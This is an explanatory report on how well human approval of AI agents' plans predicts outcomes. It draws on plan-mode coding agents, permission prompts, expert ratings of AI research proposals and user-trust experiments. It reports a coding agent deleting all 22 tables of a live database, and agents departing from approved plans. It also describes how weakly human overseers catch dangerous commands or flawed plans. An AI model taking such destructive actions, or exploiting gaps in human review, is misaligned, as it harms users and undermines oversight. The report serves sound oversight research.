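# How well human approval of AI plans before execution predicts the outcomes

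## What approving a plan means and how its predictive value is measured

AI agents are programs built on language models that can act as well as write. Many describe their plans before acting, and a person then decides whether they may go ahead. This approval step gives protection only to the extent that people can tell from a description which plans will work. Testing whether they can requires carrying out plans and comparing the results with the earlier decisions.

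Consider a developer who maintains a blogging site. Its database marks each post as published or unpublished in a yes-or-no column, and the developer wants a richer "status" column with room for values such as "draft" and "archived". A coding agent, which can edit files and run commands, reads the code and proposes a migration, a change to the structure of the live database, in six steps:

1. Add an empty status column beside the old one.
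2. Change the application so that it writes to both columns.
3. Fill in the new column for all existing posts.
4. Change the application so that it reads from the new column.
5. Stop writing to the old column.
6. Delete the old column.

The agent then waits for a yes or a no. The order of the steps is sensible, and Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations*, a guide from a database software maker, recommends the same pattern for much the same change. Still, the developer can't tell from six lines whether the migration will work. A nightly billing script that nobody remembers might read the old column, or step 3 might lock a very large table for an hour. The developer can undo any of the first five steps with some effort, but the sixth destroys data.

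A *plan* is a description of the steps an AI proposes to take, or to have others take, given before anyone carries them out. The *overseer* is the person who judges the plan, here the developer. *Approval* is the overseer's favourable judgement before anyone knows the results, expressed as a yes or no or as a score. The *outcome* is what happens once the agent carries out the plan, assessed by a stated measure such as task success, performance or harm done.

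Whether approval predicts success depends on the test of success. A plan that silently makes unpublished posts public will pass if the test is that the migration finishes without an error message, but fail if the test is that every reader still sees the same posts a month later. An overseer who predicts error messages well might still be bad at predicting what readers will see a month later.

### How plan approval differs from other checks

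Plan approval comes before the work begins. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode for this. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent may read files and run commands to explore, but in ordinary sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves its plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work under automatic checks, approve it and review every edit, or reject it and say what to change. Approval can therefore be followed by a lot of checking or very little. When there is a lot, a good outcome may owe as much to the corrections as to the plan.

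With a permission prompt, a human approves or rejects a single command just before the agent runs it. Some dangers exist only at that level. According to a developer's report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a coding agent was repairing a database's layout when it ran a command that needs the address of a disposable test database. The agent supplied the address of the live database instead, and the software deleted all 22 tables. If a plan had included the line "compare the two layouts", an overseer would have had no reason to object to it.

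Review of finished work comes last, when a reviewer reads the changed lines of code, known as a diff. The reviewer has far more information than someone reviewing a plan, but rework is slow by then, which is why Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* argues for correcting the plan first. A diff also leaves out some of what the agent did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose secrets, without changing the code.

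People who are careful at one of these checks may not be careful at another. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Part of that gap probably does not come from carelessness, since most single commands are routine and users often reject a plan just to request changes. Whatever the cause, findings about permission prompts cannot substitute for findings about plans.

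In practice, the checks also depend on one another. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Several judged the finished work by how good the plan had seemed, assuming the agent had followed it. Such a review repeats any mistake the overseer made when approving the plan.

### Three uses of approval

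The most obvious use of approval is to decide whether a plan runs. The overseer must judge whether the plan's chance of success is high enough for the stakes, and knowing that it is better than another plan doesn't settle that. If success brings a benefit B and failure does harm C, running the plan does more good than harm on average when its chance of success exceeds C/(B + C). For a migration whose failure would do three times as much harm as its success would do good, the threshold is 75%.

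An overseer can also use approval to choose among plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, describes one developer who had two models write plans from similar prompts, borrow each other's good ideas, and then merge and check the result. To choose well, the overseer only needs to judge the differences between plans correctly, since overrating every plan by the same amount doesn't change which one wins. Accuracy matters most among the plans that look best, but the top-rated option among many tends to turn out worse than its rating, an effect called the optimizer's curse. All the candidates may also be bad, so the overseer still needs a gate to reject plans that aren't good enough.

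Finally, AI developers can use approval as a training reward, which makes the system more likely to propose whatever overseers score highly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method from Google DeepMind. The overseer scores each action by how much it seems to improve the prospects for the rest of the task, and the score may not depend on the action's actual results. The overseer must therefore repeatedly predict the value of a single step in a longer course of action, and the steps may be unlike any the overseer has seen. An error that affects all scores equally does little damage, because the best-scoring step stays the same, but errors that favor certain kinds of steps are much worse. If overseers overrate steps that come with confident explanations, training will produce more confident explanations, and later plans will no longer resemble the ones used to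 test the overseers.

### From approvals to probabilities

Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 60 are good, meaning they would succeed if the agent carried them out, and 40 are bad, meaning they would fail. The *base rate* is the share of all proposed plans that are good, here 60%. It is also the success rate of an overseer who approves everything. Two overseers judge these 100 plans. Both approve 85% of the good plans, but Overseer A also approves 85% of the bad ones, while Overseer B approves only 40% of them.

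| | Good plans | Bad plans | Total | Share that would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 51 | 34 | 85 | 60% |
| A rejects | 9 | 6 | 15 | 60% |
| B approves | 51 | 16 | 67 | 76% |
| B rejects | 9 | 24 | 33 | 27% |

Of the 85 plans overseer A approves, 51 succeed. That is 60%, the same rate as approving every plan, so A's approval does not predict success, however carefully A reads the plans. Of the 67 plans B approves, 51 succeed, or 76%. B rejects 24 plans that would have failed and nine that would have succeeded. If a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, approved plans must succeed at least 75% of the time to be worth executing. B's approvals just meet that threshold, and A's fall well short.

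Approval rates alone do not distinguish the two. An overseer who rejected 33 plans at random would match B's approval rate and, on average, A's success rate. For the same reason, knowing that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans does not show whether they reject the right ones. In real use, the outcomes of rejected plans are also usually unknown because nobody carries those plans out, a problem known as selective labels.

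What separates A from B is a single number, which falls out of the table. Among the plans that B approves, the ratio of good to bad is 51 to 16. Writing each count as a number of plans times a rate of approval gives

$$\frac{51}{16} = \frac{60 \times 0.85}{40 \times 0.40} = \frac{60}{40} \times \frac{0.85}{0.40}$$

The odds of success before anyone judged the plans are 60/40, or 1.5. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier an overseer is to approve a good plan than a bad one, which for overseer B is 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% probability of success. For overseer A the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.85 = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, so A's approval carries no information about the outcome. The likelihood ratio for a rejection by B is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, which lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.375, or the 27% probability in the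 bottom row.

*Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) sets out the same rule, which doctors use to interpret diagnostic tests. What a positive result means depends on how common the disease was to begin with, and what an approval means likewise depends on how often the agent's plans succeed. If only 20% of an agent's plans succeed, 35% of the plans overseer B approves will succeed. If 90% of the agent's plans succeed, the figure is 95%. A high success rate among approved plans may therefore owe more to the agent than to the overseer, so it means little unless the base rate is reported with it.

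The share of bad plans that an overseer approves also limits the likelihood ratio, because the overseer can at most approve all of the good ones. In an experiment on single commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. Even if the testers had approved every harmless command, the likelihood ratio of their approval could not have exceeded 1/0.864, or about 1.16. That limit is very low, even considering that the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, and that Anthropic published the result in support of replacing such prompts with an automatic check.

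A person's likelihood ratio can change. In the same experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The accuracy of medical tests also varies. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which tests gave more false alarms among healthy people where the disease was more common. A likelihood ratio measured on one mix of plans may not hold on another, particularly if the bad plans in the new mix are harder to spot.

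### Correlation and calibration

A yes or no leaves out much of what an overseer thinks about a plan. Many overseers give scores instead, and many outcomes also vary by degree. For example, a migration may take the site down for ten minutes or ten hours. The usual measure is then *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when higher scores tend to go with better outcomes. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line prediction from the scores accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9%. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores with the order of the outcomes. When the outcome is simply success or failure, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen plan that succeeded has a higher score than a randomly chosen plan that failed. Random scores give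 an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The measured correlation between approval scores and success depends on which plans are compared. An overseer may know that adding a column is easy and that moving a payments table is hard, and score the plans accordingly. Those scores will correlate with success across all tasks. But if the same overseer has to choose among three plans for moving the payments table, the choice may be no better than chance. A correlation across many tasks therefore supports using approval to screen plans for different tasks, but using it to choose among plans for one task requires evidence from comparisons of plans for the same task.

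All these measures assess ranking and ignore whether the scores are too high or too low overall. *Calibration* is the match between predicted and actual results. When a calibrated overseer gives plans a 70% chance of success, 70% of them succeed. Suppose an overseer sorts 300 plans into three groups of 100 and gives them chances of 90%, 80% and 70%. The agent carries them all out, and 70, 60 and 50 succeed, respectively. The overseer ranked the groups correctly but overestimated each success rate by 20 percentage points. These estimates are useful for choosing between plans. But if the overseer approves every plan with an estimated chance of at least 75%, 200 plans pass, although none of the groups has a success rate that high. An overseer who gives all 300 plans a 60% chance has the opposite problem, because the estimates are calibrated on average but don't distinguish good plans from bad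 ones.

A model can rank patients by risk about as well as another and still be less well calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUC overestimated risk. With treatment offered at an estimated risk of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated model selected 110.

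Steady optimism is the easier of the two faults to correct. Once the overseer above has a record of outcomes, subtracting 20 points from every estimate corrects it, but no such adjustment can make the estimates rank plans if they didn't already. The correction works only while conditions stay similar. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer. Similarly, an overseer whose expectations come from easy tasks is likely to overestimate success on hard ones.

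### Where the prediction can break

Between an overseer's yes and a good outcome, things can go wrong in four places:

- The plan omits something that matters, such as the billing script that reads the old column. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that under-specified plans led agents to misinterpret goals and overlook constraints.
- The overseer misjudges what the plan does contain, for example by failing to see that step 3 will lock the table.
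- The agent departs from the plan. In the workflow that *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) lays out, the agent has to review any material adjustments before it reports its results.
- The world changes after the approval, as when a colleague releases a new feature that depends on the old column.

A more careful or better-informed overseer will misjudge less and notice more omissions. But departures from the plan and later changes happen after the overseer decides, so they limit how well even a perfect judge of plans could predict outcomes. If they cause one sound plan in five to fail, no overseer should expect more than 80% of approved plans to succeed.

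## Expert ratings of research plans compared with the results

Carrying out plans that overseers disliked as well as those they liked is expensive. The most thorough attempt so far covers a single field, natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers handle human language. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out 43 research proposals that experts had already rated, then had other experts rate the finished projects. The *ideation-execution gap* is the change in an idea's score from the proposal to the finished project.

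### How the experts rated and ran the proposals

The proposals and their first ratings come from an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024). In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, they asked 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each on a topic such as social bias, coding or factual accuracy. Every idea had to concern prompting, meaning new ways of wording or sequencing instructions to a language model. Prompting needs little computing hardware, so one person can finish a project in a few months.

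An AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, supplied one idea on the same topic for each human idea. It wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and ranked the distinct ones in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. One of the researchers also chose 49 AI ideas by hand from the same output. Every proposal followed one template, with a problem, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them all in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones.

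Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They scored each idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. They rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones on novelty (5.64 against 4.84) and expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13), but chance could easily produce a difference as small as the one in expected effectiveness.

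Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers can see the results.

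For the execution study, the researchers signed up 66 people, and 43 of them finished. Each named some preferred topics and then received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen of the finished projects came from human ideas and 24 from AI ideas. The people who finished spent an average of 103 hours writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a paper of at least four pages. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. The papers and code received 181 reviews from 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas.

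The random assignment largely avoids the problem of selective labels, since executors could not pick the ideas that looked best. However, Si and colleagues dropped one idea because its executor found it too vague to carry out without inventing a method, so at least one clear failure is missing from the results.

### How the scores changed

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change |
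|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas had the higher average on all four measures before execution and the lower average on all four afterwards. On the form for finished projects, an effectiveness score of 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, 5 means mixed results and 3 means roughly no improvement. Reviewers had expected the AI ideas to bring noticeable improvements, but they rated the finished AI projects between mixed results and roughly no improvement.

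Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, and these differences were statistically significant (p-values from 0.001 to 0.025). The evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ideas is much weaker. When each idea counts once, none of the differences in scores after execution is statistically significant. Four become significant when each review counts as a separate observation, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

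Some of the fall would probably have happened without an experiment, because a rating from two to four people contains a good deal of luck, and ideas with lucky ratings tend to score lower the next time. The 24 executed AI ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with 5.48 for the agent's full set of 49 and 5.57 for the hand-picked set. The 19 executed human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If the executed ideas differed from the full sets only by luck, a second round of ratings should have lowered the AI average by about 0.5 and raised the human average by about 0.3. Together, these shifts would account for about 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes. The remaining gap of about one point is still large on this scale, but it is statistically less secure than the published p-values suggest.

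The reviewers may also have applied a harsher standard to finished papers than to proposals. The overall score of the human ideas fell by 0.63 while their other scores held steady, which fits this explanation. But a harsher standard would lower the scores of both groups, so it can't explain why those of the AI ideas fell so much further.

All these outcomes are human judgements, and a project can pass the test in its proposal without impressing reviewers. One of the human ideas aimed to make a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. Each question would pass through several copies of a model with different jobs: one to spot forbidden topics, one to answer harmless questions, one to deflect the rest and one to check the reply. The system the executor built scored 26.3% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, close to guessing, compared with 70.9% for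 the unprotected model. On a test of general knowledge, it scored only three points below the unprotected model. The plan had worked by the proposal's measure, but the reviewers gave the project 5.3 out of 10 overall, just below the standard for a major conference.

### Whether the ratings picked out the better ideas

Scores that are all too high by the same amount can still rank ideas correctly, so it is more informative to check whether ideas rated higher beforehand also did better afterwards. Si and colleagues report the correlations between the two sets of scores. The 95% intervals below are based on the number of ideas in each group.

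| | AI ideas (24) | 95% interval | Human ideas (19) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.42 to 0.39 | −0.08 | −0.52 to 0.38 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | −0.64 to 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.27 to 0.60 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | −0.25 to 0.54 | 0.02 | −0.44 to 0.47 |
| Overall | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.32 to 0.57 |

The intervals use a standard transformation of the correlation *r*, which makes its sampling error roughly normal for a sample of *n* ideas:

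$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For the effectiveness of AI ideas, the correlation is *r* = 0.172, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.54 (calculated from Fisher's *z* = 0.174 ± 0.428).

A correlation is easier to grasp as a choice between two plans. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the plan with the higher rating turns out to be the better one with probability

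$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At *r* = 0.17 that is about 56%, slightly better than chance, and the interval runs from 42% to 68%. So these experts probably weren't good at spotting effective AI ideas, but the data can't show whether they had a modest, useful skill or none. For excitement, the interval is 28% to 53%. An overseer who approved the most exciting AI ideas would have gained almost nothing at best, and might have done real harm. But excitement has the most extreme of the eight correlations, and the most extreme of eight noisy estimates is usually an overestimate of the effect's size. The intervals for all eight correlations include zero.

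The ratings predict results weakly partly because they are noisy. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), Yu, Zou and colleagues reanalysed the original reviews of 98 of the proposals. They split each idea's ratings at random into two groups and compared the averages, which had a correlation of 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. Adjusted for the small size of each half, the estimated reliability of the full set of ratings is 0.42 for novelty and 0.22 for feasibility, both with wide margins of error. In standard measurement theory, a rating's expected correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so even with a perfect measure of success, the expected correlations would be at most about 0.64 for novelty and 0.47 for feasibility.

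Expert ratings of finished work also appear to be noisy. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of completed reports by AI research systems, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, though the test covered just ten pairs.

If expected effectiveness and measured effectiveness each had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.17 between them would correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.43. This would help an organisation that can average the opinions of many reviewers, but not an overseer who decides alone, because the noise in that person's judgment would affect the decision.

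### Why the AI ideas lost so much

Si and colleagues checked whether the executors had damaged the AI ideas while adapting them. They counted an average of 2.9 changes per project for human ideas and 3.1 for AI ideas, all to details such as datasets, models and metrics. Some changes were unavoidable. In one case, this was because an AI proposal called for a collection of ethical dilemmas that does not exist. Reviewers compared each paper with an outline of the original idea and found the two groups about equally faithful.

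In six ideas, all of them AI-generated, the executors replaced the proposed human evaluation of the language model's answers, often by native speakers or other experts, with automatic scoring to save time and money. For one of these proposals, about adapting to different cultures, a reviewer had singled out the analysis with native speakers as a possible major contribution, and after execution a reviewer complained that the paper had no human evaluation. These substitutions probably didn't cause the fall in the AI ideas' effectiveness scores, because the fall was 1.88 points with the six ideas included and 1.92 without them.

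The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation, which is that many of them scored the proposals on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Another called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" but described how solid the paper would be if the experiments succeeded. Such scores reflect how valuable success would be without accounting for how likely it is. An overseer who judges plans this way will approve ambitious plans that are unlikely to work.

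After execution, nearly all reviewers took the measured performance into account. They also raised faults that reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned, such as weak comparisons with existing methods, unusual metrics, missing analyses and heavy use of computing. Some of these could have been found without an experiment. The proposals contained experiment plans, so a reader could have asked why a plan used unusual metrics or how many calls to a language model the method would take. It is harder to know in advance whether a method will beat a simple alternative. For example, one AI idea for more empathetic replies did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, which reviewers could not have determined from the proposal alone.

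This explanation is incomplete, because reviewers presumably gave the human proposals the same benefit of the doubt, and those kept their scores. Researchers may drop ideas that they know from experience won't work before writing them down. Or the difference may come from how the agent's ideas were selected. It submitted the few ideas out of thousands that a language model ranked highest, whereas 37 of the 49 human writers came up with theirs on the spot. The study can't separate these possibilities, and its evidence about causes comes from sorting comments by hand, not from varying what reviewers saw.

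The result also may not hold for other kinds of research or for newer models. The ideas all concerned prompting, and research that needs large datasets or long training runs could turn out differently. The AI ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old. Researchers have since rated proposals from newer systems. For *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on proposals from 14 models and five agent systems. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers also rated each idea's expected success, because an original idea can fail in execution. But ratings of proposals alone can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

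One result goes in the opposite direction. *HARPA* (2025) describes a system that builds research proposals from the literature, and experts preferred its proposals to those of an earlier AI system. When an automated research program then ran the proposals that people had evaluated, it recorded 20 successes for the new system and 11 for the older one. The experts preferred the system that had more successes, but these totals don't show whether they could also pick the better of two proposals from the same system.

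### Choosing the better of two ideas

A score out of ten can mean different things to different reviewers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts which of two competing methods had won on more benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods. They took the pairs from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. A pair might be two ways to make a language model break its safety rules, and each had results on at least three benchmarks. The outcome depends on these results rather than on reviewers' opinions, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the execution study.

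Twenty-five NLP researchers took part, five for each of five topics. About two thirds had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement. The majority of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling opinions should help if individual errors are random, but it did not raise accuracy above chance here. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill, though the test found no sign of it.

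Wen and colleagues also give a higher figure of 60.0%, the combined accuracy of the best expert on each topic, but they picked those experts by their results on the same 45 pairs. If five people flipped coins for nine pairs, the most accurate would get about 69% right on average, so the 60.0% is no evidence that some experts could do the task. The agreement among the experts is also weak evidence of a shared understanding of the field. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time.

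Mathematical complexity misled the experts, who often chose the more mathematical method in pairs where it had done worse. A plan's sophistication is easier to see on the page than its effectiveness, so people could well make the same mistake with other kinds of plans.

The 45 pairs may make experts look worse than they are. Wen and colleagues describe the set as challenging. Its methods also come from published papers, either as the main proposal or as a comparison, so somebody had already weeded out most of the hopeless ideas. An overseer who can't tell which of two published methods works better may still be able to reject a hopeless plan. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that experts struggle to choose among good plans than that they struggle to screen out bad ones.

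The same task also shows that the descriptions contain information the experts failed to use. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it an agent that searched for related papers, read them in full and summarised the relevant parts. This system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. That is seven more than the experts' majority, a small lead given that the system's interval runs from about 50% to 77%.

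The full test set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence. The system was right on 77% of them. Every pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date, so the system could not look up the answer. Wen and colleagues showed the system each pair in both orders and counted its answer as wrong if it changed.

The model learned this skill from the training examples. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little or no better, even with the same search tool. Training the model on its own written reasoning did not help either. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that newer models forecast some machine learning experiments better than chance.

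Wen and colleagues also checked whether their system relied on superficial cues. In one test, they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and the system still performed well. They then used a language model to generate hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as favouring mathematical ideas. The system was right on about 80% of pairs where the more mathematical idea won and 74% where it lost. It favoured complex and specialised ideas, and its accuracy fell to roughly 61% or 62% on pairs where such ideas lost.

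Wen and colleagues tested the system on unpublished projects from the execution study. It correctly predicted whether a new idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. The 95% interval is about 47% to 78%, which includes chance. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the new ideas won, because if most of them failed, always predicting a win for the existing method would score well.

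### Hypotheses that went to the laboratory

In biology and medicine, researchers can test a hypothesis in the laboratory instead of relying on a reviewer's verdict. The ideal study would have scientists rate many AI hypotheses and would then test all of them, including those the scientists rejected. Most published work so far includes either the ratings or the tests, but not both.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of ratings, in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took the research questions from scientists' recent preprints, had 26 language models and AI research systems propose hypotheses, and sent five of these to the scientists who wrote each preprint. In total, 6,749 scientists rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. Their willingness to adopt a hypothesis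 depended most on how probable they thought it was, as one would hope of an overseer. But they also gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own.

The researchers' preference for AI hypotheses close to their own may be bias. It may also reflect knowledge, because they had already written up their studies, and a hypothesis close to theirs may have been close to what they had found. Bao and colleagues collected only ratings, and distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the AI hypotheses.

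In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), expert reviewers recommended pursuing 76% of AI hypotheses about persuasion as serious research projects, with an average confidence of 4.3 out of 5. These figures don't show whether the experts were right, because an overseer whose approval carries no information could give the same ratings.

Laboratory tests without prior ratings still give a base rate for success. *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* reports a test in which GPT-4 proposed pairs of approved non-cancer drugs meant to work together against a type of breast cancer cell. Three of the first 12 combinations beat the positive controls, which were known combinations used for comparison. After GPT-4 saw those results, three of its next four combinations showed positive synergy, meaning that the drugs did more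 together than separately. If 25% is typical for first attempts, an expert whose approval had a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the success rate among approved combinations to 40%. Such an expert would save some work in a laboratory that can test a dozen pairs cheaply, but 40% may still be far too low where each test is expensive or dangerous.

One experiment tested drugs chosen by an expert alongside drugs suggested by an AI system. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the researcher Gary Peltz asked its Co-Scientist system for three existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two more himself, based on their prominence in the research literature. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the three AI suggestions blocked fibrosis, while neither of Peltz's drugs helped. The peer-reviewed paper, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*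 (2025), covers 25 drugs in all and confirms that two of the AI's recommendations had a significant effect.

The comparison suggests that an expert judging which drugs are promising can miss ones that work, especially when the expert follows what others have already studied. But the comparison is very small, with only five drugs. If two of the five work, there is a 30% chance that both would be among the AI's three by luck alone. Peltz also tested every drug the AI suggested, so the experiment can't show whether an expert's rejections would have been right.

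## Users' approval of plans from AI assistants and coding agents

It is hard to predict whether a new research method will work. People might be better at judging plans for errands such as booking a flight, because they know what a good result looks like. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. An AI assistant running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six tasks. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The assistant then carried out the plan in a simulation, and the researchers compared its actions with a list of correct ones.

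The researchers also scored every plan from 1 to 5. A plan earned a 5 if it covered all the task's requirements and gave every necessary detail. Plans that earned a 5 count as sound here. The researchers picked the tasks so that three of the assistant's plans were sound and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could check and correct each action as the assistant worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

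### Trust in sound and flawed plans

The 63 people who could neither edit nor correct anything give the clearest evidence, because nothing they did could change the results.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
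| Set and change alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted the sound plans 87.3% of the time and the flawed ones 86.0% of the time. The likelihood ratio of their trust was therefore

$$\frac{(0.94+0.87+0.81)/3}{(0.89+0.79+0.90)/3}=\frac{0.873}{0.860}\approx 1.016$$

If half of all plans are sound, a "yes" from such a person raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50% to 50.4%, and a "no" lowers it to 47.5%. Treating all 378 judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 1.10 for the ratio between the rates of trust in sound and flawed plans. Even at 1.10, trust would be nearly useless as a guide to which of these six plans were sound. Another 64 people, who saw the same plans but could later correct the assistant's actions, did no better. They trusted 87%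 of the sound plans and 89% of the flawed ones.

Whether a plan is sound doesn't fully determine whether it succeeds. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, yet 78% of its runs ended correctly. Across the six tasks, 53.5% of runs succeeded. Weighting each task by how many people trusted its plan raises the success rate only to 54.0%, whereas approving only the three sound plans would have raised it to 66%. The plans therefore contained useful information about the outcome, but participants missed almost all of it.

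Across all four groups, plan quality had a rank correlation of 0.40 with successful execution, but only 0.06 with participants' trust in the plan.

To spot the flaws, people had to remember how the assistant turned steps into actions as well as understand the task, which helps explain why they missed them. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both trades, with sensible sub-steps for each, under a single main step. But the assistant could take only one action per main step, so it made the first trade and skipped the second. In the repair task, the plan ended by sending the user a notification, but the assistant had no action for doing that.

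The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary users overlook flaws that depend on how the agent works, but much weaker evidence that they would approve a plan to fly to the wrong city. He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to how plausible the plans looked, since all of them had a clear structure and covered most of the requirements. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers couldn't test it because they didn't vary how plausible the plans looked.

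The design also confounds plan quality with task risk. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, such as moving money, and all three sound plans were for safer tasks. This probably made participants seem better at spotting flawed plans than they were. People who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (a rank correlation of −0.29), so some may have distrusted a flawed plan only because the task seemed risky. Comparing plans for equally risky tasks might even have given a ratio below 1.

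A more serious limitation is that the researchers asked participants about trust but gave them no decision to make. The assistant carried out the plan whatever they answered, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Someone who must approve a real payment may read more slowly. The study also covers only six plans, all from a model that is now several years old. Newer assistants probably make fewer formatting mistakes, which would raise the base rate of success without making users better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

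### Editing plans and checking actions

Letting people edit a plan should help, because they have to engage with it and can fix the problems they find. The participants who could edit also earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result. Of the 121 people in the two editing groups, 104 changed at least one plan.

Editing improved one flawed plan, for the currency trades, raising its average quality from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 and its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing lowered the quality of all three sound plans and of the flawed repair plan. The alarm plan declined most. When the assistant ran the plans without further checks, editing reduced the alarm plan's average quality from 5.0 to 4.3 and its success rate from 95% to 75%.

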